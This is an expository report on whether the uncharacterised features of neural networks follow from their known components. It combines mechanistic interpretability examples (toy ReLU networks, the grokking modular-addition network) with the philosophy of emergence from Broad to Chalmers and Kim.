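# Whether the uncharacterised features of neural networks can be explained by their known components

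## What is known about a trained network and what is not

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large neural networks. A program converts text into numbers, and the network uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat every step exactly, but nobody can explain how it does most of what it does. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computation inside the network. Much of this work studies features, which are properties that a network represents internally and uses in its computation, such as the language of a text or whether a noun is plural. Researchers have described some features well, but they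 have no accurate description of many others that affect what the network does.

### Components and activations

The smallest part of a network is a weight, a single number by which the network multiplies a value. A neuron takes several values, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer.

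Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons whose biases are zero. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If the inputs are 3 and 1, then h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0. The pair (2, 0) is the layer's activation, the list of numbers it produces for that input. One can also treat the activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Inputs of 1 and 4 give the activation (0, 3). If the next layer adds the two numbers, it outputs 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. In general, it outputs the distance between the two inputs, although neither h₁ nor h₂ computes that distance by itself.

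For layers of any size, the same calculation on an input x is W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the tables W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives this as the classic form of one of the two kinds of block in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other kind consists of attention heads, which move and combine information between positions in the text. Each block adds its output to a running vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks before that point. Weights, neurons, attention heads and layers are all components, meaning parts of the network as built, each with an operation we can write down exactly.

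### How training sets the weights

A person chose the weights in the example above, but a real network gets its weights from training. Suppose the first neuron's first weight had started at 0.8 instead of 1. On the inputs 3 and 1, the output would be 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, where the right answer is 2, and the squared error would be 0.36. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −3.6, so increasing the weight slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight becomes 0.98 and the output 1.94. Training adjusts all the weights at once in this way, over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, the error measures how badly the network predicted the next token.

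People choose a network's architecture, data and objective, and training determines the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process. They don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they don't. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, finds this odd, because engineers normally reverse engineer a machine that somebody else built and won't explain, whereas here the makers have to reverse engineer their own product. Claude's developers acknowledge in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the model learns its own strategies in training and that they don't understand how it does most of the things it does.

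### What counts as a feature

A feature here means a property or variable that the network represents in its activations and that can affect its output. Distance is a feature of the small network above, and it is represented by the sum of two neurons, not by either one alone. Features in large networks also usually do not correspond to single components. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and one proposed reason is that networks store features along overlapping directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers cannot look them up in the list of parts and have to posit them before searching for them.

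The word "feature" causes some confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and for the property of the input that this represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In the small network, the vehicle is the sum h₁ + h₂, and the content is how far apart the two inputs are.

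Not everything that correlates with a property represents it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi report them as follows:

- **Information.** The activations correlate with the property closely enough that a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, could predict it.
- **Use.** The network uses this information for its task, so that removing the information makes its performance worse.
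- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can get the property wrong. If one copies in the relevant information from another input that has the property, the network becomes predictably more likely to treat the present input as having it too.

The small network shows why information alone is not enough. Its activation reveals which of the two inputs is larger, because h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁ − x₂, and a probe for "the first input is larger" would score perfectly. But this information has no effect on the output, because the next layer only adds h₁ and h₂, so replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2) still gives 2. Distance, by contrast, passes every test. When the actual inputs are two apart, overwriting (2, 0) with (5, 0) makes the network output 5, as it would for inputs five apart.

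The third condition is the contested one. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, includes it because representations should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding's toy example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition because even a mostly inaccurate representation can produce reliable success within a particular task, so accuracy and error explain nothing by themselves. Harding offers the three conditions only as building blocks for a strict definition. The dispute over the third matters little here, because information and use are enough to show that something in the activations contributes to the model's behaviour.

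### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for finding features assume that they take a particular form. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it reads

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

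where h(x) is the activation for input x, each w is a fixed direction, and each ρ(x) is the value of one feature on that input. The small network fits the formula exactly. Its activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) times the direction (1, 0), plus ReLU(x₂ − x₁) times the direction (0, 1).

The hypothesis concerns only how a layer stores feature values. The steps that compute those values from the input can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and in the example they involve a ReLU. If the hypothesis holds, features are fairly easy to work with. One can strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to the activation, and estimate the feature's value by measuring how far the activation extends along that direction.

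The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all features, and a weak version, which covers only some. Considerable evidence supports the weak version, including the success of simple probes and of edits along single directions. The strong version looks false for at least some models, according to the work that Sharkey and colleagues review, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't specify the directions, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations. They often do this with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to find candidate features without human labels.

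### What an intervention shows

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change an internal value while the network runs and observe what happens to the output. They may set the value to zero (ablation) or replace it with the value from a different input (patching). In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model is run on "the capital of France is" with activations patched in from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect anything the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

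Interventions can settle whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and probes can read from its activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. This alone doesn't show that the network tracks the board, because the activations might record only the moves, with the probe reconstructing the board from them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how researchers tested this by editing the activations that the probe relied on. The network's output changed as one would expect if it were using those activations to keep track of the board.

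An intervention still supports only a narrow conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, researchers have shown an effect on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts. The same problem arises in the two-neuron layer. Someone who sets h₁ to zero and tests only inputs where x₂ is larger will see no change and may conclude that the first neuron is useless. On the inputs 3 and 1, however, the same edit changes the output from 2 to 0.

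### Uncharacterised features

A person may not know where a feature is, what it responds to, or what the network does with it.

If a model reliably writes "these apples" and "this apple", we can be confident that it somehow distinguishes plural from singular, even if we don't know where in its activations the distinction lies.

In other cases, researchers know that editing a direction changes the output, but not which inputs activate it. The usual approach is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common, but this can produce a label that looks convincing and is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The method also tends to produce plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions.

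Finally, researchers may know where a feature is and what it responds to without knowing its role. A successful probe leaves them in this position. Shi and colleagues propose a scale of claims about features that makes a similar distinction. It separates the claims that a decoder can read a feature's value, that researchers have recovered the feature's true direction, and that changing the feature alters behaviour through the supposed pathway. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. The highest level of the scale is an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it was never fitted to.

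An uncharacterised feature is one that the network uses but for which at least one of these questions (where it is, what it responds to, what effect it has) has no answer or a wrong one. A description can be accurate even if there is no everyday word for the feature. For example, "the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero" is a good description of h₁. Because the term refers to what people know, a feature can stop being uncharacterised without any change to the network's weights.

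### Complete arithmetic, incomplete understanding

This ignorance is strange because researchers know exactly which operations a network performs. In most sciences, instruments limit what researchers can find out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers studying neural networks can make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly, and alter any internal value as precisely as they like. They use the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any information-processing machine: what problem it solves and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and how the hardware carries out the procedure. People know essentially everything about neural networks at the third level, which consists only of matrix multiplications and similar operations, but much less at the other two.

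In the two-neuron example, one line of algebra connects the levels, and a brief look at the four weights is enough to see that the network measures how far apart two numbers are. Making this connection quickly gets harder in larger networks. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract 12, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they could see every weight. In a large language model, as Gyges writes, each word of a poem depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and millions or billions of weights.

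A trained network's features may be uncharacterised only because the network is so large, in which case enough patient work would characterise them. That claim needs an argument, because someone can know every part of a thing without being able to explain what the whole does. The question is whether the network's components already account for these features, so that only the description is missing, or whether some features would remain unexplained even for someone who knew every component and could compute without limit.

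## Explanatory gaps and descriptive gaps

An explanatory gap is anything about a whole that would remain unexplained even to someone who knew all its parts and their arrangement and could compute without limit. A descriptive gap is anything that follows from the parts and their arrangement but that nobody has yet worked out, located or put into words. Someone who has the four weights of the two-neuron layer but hasn't done the algebra faces a descriptive gap, because the weights already determine what the layer computes.

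"Descriptive gap" is a working term. "Explanatory gap" is established, but it usually means something narrower than it does here. Levine (1983) introduced it in *Materialism and Qualia* for the problem of why brain activity should feel like anything. Mehta's *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps* extends it to other subjects such as morality, where someone can know every other fact about an action and still sensibly ask whether it is good. In this report, the term covers any property of any whole.

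The distinction is older than either term. It goes back to a dispute about whether living things are machines.

### Broad's archangel

In the early twentieth century, mechanists held that physics and chemistry could account for life, and vitalists denied it. The British philosopher C. D. Broad, in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), complained that one never quite knew what either side meant, and set out to say exactly what was at issue. Suppose that a whole consists of parts A, B and C in some relation R. In Broad's sense, a property of this whole is emergent if two things are true:

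- Every whole with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation has the property, so the parts and their arrangement determine it.
- Nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave in isolation or in wholes of other kinds.

A mechanist accepts the first statement and rejects the second.

Broad's best-known example is common salt. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the only way to learn how salt behaves was to study salt itself. It could not be deduced from studying sodium and chlorine separately, along with other compounds of each, such as sodium sulphate and silver chloride. But someone who has never seen a clock can predict exactly what it will do from a description of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics.

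Broad traced the difference to a rule that people tend to overlook, the one for how the separate behaviours of the parts combine. Explaining a whole from its parts requires this rule as well as knowledge of how each part behaves separately. For example, two taps may each fill a tank at a known rate, but together they may not fill it at the sum of those rates. If they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the volume of the water changes on mixing. Mechanics has a simple, well-tested rule for combining forces, but chemistry as Broad knew it had no general rule for combining elements, and the law for each compound seemed to be "unique and ultimate".

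Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. He wanted to exclude the possibility that chemists just weren't clever enough to find the rule. The archangel can predict the properties of silver chloride without seeing a sample if chemistry is mechanistic, but can't predict them any better than we can if chemistry is emergent. The test for an explanatory gap is a version of this thought experiment.

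Broad thought that even in a mechanistic world the archangel couldn't work out what ammonia smells like. From the structure of atoms, it could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that ammonia is a gas which dissolves readily in water. It could also predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerve. But it couldn't even know that these changes come with a smell unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia for itself.

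### What became of the salt example

Soon after Broad made his case, Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics (1926), and physicists used it to explain chemical bonds. Symons (2018) recounts in *Brute Facts about Emergence* that the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later judged that the emergentists' main doctrines look "kooky" on current evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* dates emergentism's decline from this period and names molecular biochemistry as another cause.

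In the modern explanation of salt, a sodium atom easily loses its outermost electron and a chlorine atom easily gains one. This gives them opposite electric charges, so they attract each other and stack into a crystal. Salt dissolves because water molecules have a slightly positive side and a slightly negative side, which lets them pull the charged atoms off the crystal. The same laws cover silver chloride, which barely dissolves because its atoms hold together too tightly.

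Broad had allowed for this outcome. He thought it very probable that the atoms of every element consist of the same few kinds of charged particle, and he said that if one set of laws governs these particles in every combination, the archangel could deduce the whole of chemistry. But physicists started their successful explanation from electrons and nuclei, whereas Broad had asked about sodium and chlorine as separate substances. Someone who knew only how the two elements behave separately might still be unable to deduce how salt behaves.

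Not everyone agrees that physics has absorbed chemistry. Symons reports an argument from isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different structures. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are isomers, and the exact quantum description of their energy that goes into Schrödinger's equation is the same for both, yet ethanol mixes with water much more readily. Robin Hendry and others conclude that the equation alone can't yield a molecule's structure, and so can't yield the chemical properties that depend on it. This makes it difficult to derive chemistry from a list of particles alone, but it is less of a difficulty for the test, which supplies the arrangement along with the parts. Broad himself attributed the different behaviour of two isomers, acetone and propionaldehyde, to their different structures.

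The fate of the salt example also shows that our current inability to explain something is weak evidence that it can't be explained. Symons points out that lacking an explanation is different from knowing that there is none. In a few cases, physicists do know that there is none. For example, John Bell proved that no theory in which particles influence each other only locally can reproduce certain predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have confirmed those predictions. Broad had no such proof for salt. Anyone who claims that a gap is explanatory needs an argument that a deduction is impossible, not just a history of failed attempts.

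### Strong emergence and the case of pain

The smell of ammonia has held up better than salt as an example of a property that can't be deduced from a substance's components. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about a lower level, and argues that consciousness is the only clear case. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain apparently couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. The idea of a world physically identical to ours where nobody is conscious also seems coherent. Chalmers concludes that, if these judgements are right, nature must contain additional fundamental laws that connect physical states with experiences.

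Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level rules, though many such phenomena still follow from those rules. The standard example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some of the resulting patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although movement isn't part of the rules. One can derive every glider from the rules and the starting grid. In an older note attached to the same text, Chalmers lists neural networks as another example of properties that one can deduce, "perhaps with great difficulty". The philosopher Mark Bedau defines weak emergence more strictly, limiting it to what one can derive by simulating the system step by step. Weak emergence in Bedau's sense leaves at most a descriptive gap.

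Levine tried to say what makes consciousness different by comparing the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Before people knew what heat was, they knew it by its effects, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand and making some gases rise. Once we know how moving molecules produce these effects, there is nothing more about heat to understand. Pain also has effects, such as warning of damage and making us pull away, and C-fibres can explain those. But pain also hurts, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel that way. The statement about C-fibres might still be true even if we can't see why, so Levine doesn't conclude that pain is non-physical.

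The example of heat suggests a general method for closing gaps, which is to describe a property by what it does and then show that the parts do it. Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, writes this out as a formal deduction. Kim takes "water" to mean roughly "the local watery stuff", where "watery" stands for everything by which people ordinarily recognise water: it is transparent, quenches thirst, flows in a certain way, freezes and boils at certain temperatures, and dissolves sugar but not butter. The deduction then runs:

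1. Lake Michigan is filled with H₂O.
2. The local watery stuff is H₂O.
3. Water is the local watery stuff.
4. Therefore Lake Michigan is filled with water.

Physics supplies the second line, because it can explain why large numbers of H₂O molecules are transparent, flow as they do and dissolve sugar. The third line follows from the meaning of the word. If a role like this is all we mean by a property, and the parts demonstrably fill the role, no explanatory gap remains. The method is hard to apply to pain because pain's role doesn't seem to be all we mean by "pain".

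Kim also found an apparent contradiction in Broad's definition, under which emergent properties are fully determined by the parts but cannot be deduced from them. The archangel can deduce everything that its premises entail, so if the parts, their arrangement and their laws determine a property, the archangel can deduce it. One could add laws that connect particular arrangements of parts with new properties, as Chalmers does for consciousness, but then the parts and their own laws no longer determine the property by themselves.

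On Kim's analysis, an explanatory gap would mean that something besides the parts and their laws is at work, but Levine allows that pain might be just a physical state even though nobody could deduce how it feels. Whether both can be true depends on how closely explanation is tied to deduction.

### Whether an explanation has to be a deduction

The debate over this question has mostly used water as its example. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) hold that a reductive explanation requires a deduction, and that ordinary facts about water meet this requirement. Their premises are all the truths of microphysics, including its laws, all truths about conscious experience, a statement that nothing else exists, and a statement of who the reasoner is and what time it is. They argue that anyone who has the concept of water could deduce "water boils at 100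 degrees" from these premises a priori, meaning without further evidence from experience.

Chalmers and Jackson argue that the microphysical truths settle the shape, mass, composition and movement of every larger object, which they regard as a mere change of scale. They add that the truths about experience settle how each object looks and feels. Once all of this is settled, they argue, a claim such as "that is a body of water" has no remaining way to turn out false.

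Chalmers and Jackson argue that people can apply a concept correctly without being able to define it. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can define "water" in terms of particles. Their example is a well-known puzzle about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's inferred belief is true and justified, yet most people agree that it isn't knowledge. They can see this from the description alone, although four decades of attempts had failed to produce an accepted definition of knowledge.

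Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, to whom Chalmers and Jackson were replying, think that facts about water and life do not follow a priori from microphysics, but that we can still explain water and life reductively. *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* reports one of their points, that an inference someone can judge from an armchair may still not be a priori, because the person may be drawing on what they have learned from experience. Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can add whatever the person is relying on to the premises, and the inference then needs nothing else.

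Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, explains why water matters to the debate over physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. Some arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast between water, which supposedly follows from the physical facts, and consciousness, which doesn't. If water doesn't follow from them either, these arguments lose that contrast. Musholt's conference poster *Emergentism revisited* (2005) went further and argued that many clearly physical properties can't be reductively explained, so the gap for consciousness is only one part of a much more general problem.

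If Musholt is right, failing the deduction test doesn't show that a property is anything over and above the parts. But it matters where the deduction fails. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, separates the step from hydrogen and oxygen atoms to an H₂O molecule from the step from H₂O to water. The first goes from parts to a whole, and the second from a scientific description of the whole to an everyday concept. Block and Stalnaker's dispute with Chalmers and Jackson is about everyday concepts. Chalmers and Jackson themselves note that the disagreement would be the same if the premises already described every large object in the language of physics. So if the parts determine everything a whole does, and the only open question is whether some familiar word applies to it, it seems reasonable to call the gap descriptive. Consciousness is harder to treat this way, because many philosophers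 deny that "painfulness" is just a familiar word for something nerves do.

Other physical properties seem to fail the test because the deduction would be impossibly long. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence’s Collapse Problem*, quotes Jessica Wilson's observation that chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, can be impossible to predict even with the resources of the entire universe. Wilson takes this as a reason not to define strong emergence by what people can deduce. Fritzman instead argues that a full account of how parts can be related would need more information than the universe contains and take longer than the universe has existed, and concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

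All of these cases count as descriptive gaps because the test allows unlimited computation. Fritzman rejects the reply that a deduction need not be physically possible. But if the test limited computation to what is physically possible, whether a gap counted as explanatory would depend on how large a computer the universe could hold. A bigger universe would turn some explanatory gaps into descriptive ones, even if the parts and the whole stayed the same. Chaos doesn't prevent the deduction either, because complete knowledge of the arrangement includes the tiny differences that chaos amplifies. Kim similarly lets the archangel use every mathematical truth, including any that no formal system can prove.

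### The collapse problem

The test also depends on what we count as knowledge of a part. Complete knowledge of sodium would seem to include the fact that when sodium combines with chlorine, the result dissolves in water. But then anyone with that knowledge can deduce that salt dissolves in water without any chemistry. The philosopher Elanor Taylor calls this the collapse problem, and Fritzman explains that it applies to every kind of strong emergence. Even the smell of ammonia would be deducible if we said that nitrogen has the property of producing that smell when it combines with hydrogen and reaches a human nose.

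A deduction like this explains nothing, because its premises already contain the answer. If the properties of the parts include how they behave in this particular whole, then everything can be derived and there can be no explanatory gap.

Broad came close to noticing the problem. He wrote that one could say either that each element has countless "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of some other element, or that chemistry has no general rule of combination. He thought the choice made little difference in practice, but it matters a great deal to his definition, because if the archangel knows the latent properties, nothing is emergent. The definition works only because it restricts the archangel to knowing what the parts do in isolation or in other kinds of whole.

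Taylor suspects that this restriction, like any other way of keeping the troublesome properties off the list, is arbitrary. Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson disagree, and Fritzman goes through several of their replies. In one, sodium has the power to dissolve in water only in a thin sense, because it is a precondition for salt, which really has the power. Taylor answers that sodium and chlorine each have the power to combine into something soluble, so the parts have the power after all. Baysan and Wilson also suggest defining strong emergence relative to a chosen set of fundamental interactions, so that a power counts as new if it doesn't come from those interactions alone. Fritzman expects their debate with Taylor to end in a draw.

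We don't need to settle that debate to use the test, but we do need something like Baysan and Wilson's last suggestion. Whether the parts account for the whole has no definite answer until we list which parts, and which facts about them, we may use in the explanation. We have to make this list before asking about the whole, and not change it afterwards. Otherwise a defender of explanatory gaps can always remove facts from it, and an opponent can always add them.

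Such a list can be too short as well as too long. Broad pointed out that nobody could predict even a clock's behaviour from the separate behaviour of its parts and their arrangement alone, because the prediction also needs a rule for combining the behaviours. The list must therefore include general rules of combination that people have tested on other wholes, but not a record of everything the whole ever does. Chalmers makes a related point about chemistry. Someone who knew the position of every atom at every moment could plausibly work out where all the molecules are, even if the laws of chemistry didn't follow from the laws of physics. Starting with only the laws of physics and the initial positions is much more demanding, and success would tell us much more about whether the parts account for the whole. For a neural network, researchers can fix the list in advance, because the weights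 and operations are all recorded before anyone asks about features.

### Water, ammonia and an unknown gene

No single water molecule is liquid. A liquid keeps its volume but flows to fit its container, and only a large number of molecules can do that. Water molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay close together, but at room temperature they move too much to stay in fixed places, so they slide past each other. This explanation accounts for everything we mean by "liquid" without relying on any property that molecules have only in liquid water, since the same forces act between them in ice and steam. For thousands of years people didn't know this, and their ignorance was a descriptive gap. Part of the gap is still open, because predicting water's exact viscosity takes a great deal of computation.

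The smell of ammonia raises two questions. The first is how ammonia affects people, including how it reaches the nose, which nerves respond, and why someone recoils and says "ammonia". The archangel could answer all of that if its list of parts included the person as well as the gas. The second is what the smell is like. Broad and Chalmers both think this would stay open, which makes it a candidate for a true explanatory gap. Mehta accepts that there is a gap but argues that gaps appear wherever a concept is basic, meaning roughly that no analysis in other terms tells us what its object would have to be. A reductive account of experience could then be correct even though it will never *seem* to explain enough. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but they are at least arguing about a property that nobody has managed to define by its role.

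A gene of unknown function presents a descriptive gap, though it can look like an explanatory one. Biologists can read the gene's entire DNA sequence and still not know what it does, because the sequence is an incomplete list of the parts involved. The gene's effect also depends on the molecule that the cell makes from it, the shape that molecule takes, and the other molecules it meets. Someone who knew all of this and could compute without limit could simulate the cell with and without the gene and see what changed. The simulation might go wrong if living things obey special laws of their own, a possibility Broad left open, but molecular biology has given little reason to believe that they do. In practice, biologists narrow the gap by switching the gene off in a living cell and observing what fails, much as researchers ablate part of a neural network.

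The simulation wouldn't show why the organism has the gene. Two identical cells could have acquired the same gene in different ways, and neither cell need contain any record of how. The archangel couldn't answer this question either, but only because the answer lies in the organism's ancestry, which was never on the list. The test covers what a whole does and how it does it, and explaining where the whole came from would require adding its ancestry to the list.

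## The argument that every feature follows from the components

The list of parts for a neural network contains its weights, its architecture (which operations it performs, in what order and on which values) and its input. The rule for combining the parts is that each operation takes the results of earlier ones. With the list fixed in this way, the argument that uncharacterised features leave only a descriptive gap has three premises:

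1. The weights, the architecture and the input fix every activation and every output.
2. The activations, together with the effects that changing them would have, fix which features the network has.
3. People know the weights and the architecture exactly.

If the first two premises are true, every feature is derivable. Someone with unlimited computation, such as Broad's archangel, could run the network on every possible input, make every possible change to every activation, and record the effect on the output. The third premise rules out the possibility that some of the parts are missing, as they are for the biologist with an unknown gene. If all three premises are true, a feature can be obscure only because nobody has derived it.

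Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They describe networks as deterministic functions whose properties *supervene* on low-level mathematical facts, which means that two networks with the same low-level facts can't differ in any other property.

### A feature worked out by hand

Here is a network with two ReLU neurons whose inputs are each either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
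y = h₁ − 2h₂

There are only four possible inputs, so we can check them all.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output means "exactly one input is on", but neither neuron represents this alone. The first neuron, h₁, counts the inputs that are on, so someone could work out the answer from its value, but it is most active when both inputs are on. The second neuron, h₂, is 0 both when no input is on and when exactly one is. The network outputs 2 when both inputs are on if we set h₂ to zero, and it never outputs 1 if we set h₁ to zero.

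The feature appears when the last step combines the neurons. The first neuron counts, the second becomes active only when the count reaches 2, and subtracting the second neuron's output twice brings the total back to 0. This explanation uses only the operations that the neurons would perform in any other network. It therefore avoids the collapse problem, because it does not include "helps to detect exactly one input" among the things a neuron does.

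The description is accurate only for inputs of 0 or 1. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also give an output of 1, and inputs of 3 and 0 give −1. We can't tell from the weights which inputs the network will receive, and this will matter for the second premise.

### A network that adds on a circle

The modular addition network is a better test than a two-neuron network that can be worked out by hand, because training set its weights and nobody knew in advance what method it used. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data,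 its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. It was unclear what the network had learned that let it add unseen pairs, or why this ability seemed to appear so suddenly.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They therefore applied a Fourier transform to the weights that turn each input number into a vector. Only six wave frequencies had significant strength, and later parts of the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

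Waves are useful here because they place numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × k × a / 113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. An ordinary clock is such a circle, with 12 numbers and a frequency of 1. On it, 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the angle of 2, so adding the angles gives the right answer without a separate step to subtract 12.

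If w stands for 2πk/113, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, and add up the scores from all five frequencies.

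One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn of 113. But at frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as the same clock-like addition on several circles at once, each turning at its own speed.

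Nanda and colleagues found the third step directly in the weights. The table that converts the 512 neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the table's magnitude. Each pattern has a corresponding direction in the neurons' activations. The values along those directions closely matched the cosine and sine of the total angle, which accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation.

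They then tested the account by intervening on the network:

- They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from simple wave formulas. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change.
- They removed each of the five frequencies from the output in turn, and the error rose sharply every time. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, the error *fell* by 70%.
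- They erased the ten directions from the neurons' activations. The network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

The second test suggests that the network also contained leftovers that slightly interfered with its own method.

The account also explained the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. They found that the circular method had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Training then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Someone who saw only the outputs could have thought the network had suddenly gained a new ability.

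### What later work corrected

The outline has held up. Barez and colleagues still present trigonometric identities as the algorithm researchers recovered from such networks, but later work has changed the account of the middle of the computation.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can use a different second step. They called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock, the average of 9 and 5 lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which again points to 2. The method's weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to its centre, which has no direction. For example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10.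 The network's scores should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, and they did in one of the two main networks studied. When the researchers isolated a single circle in that network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

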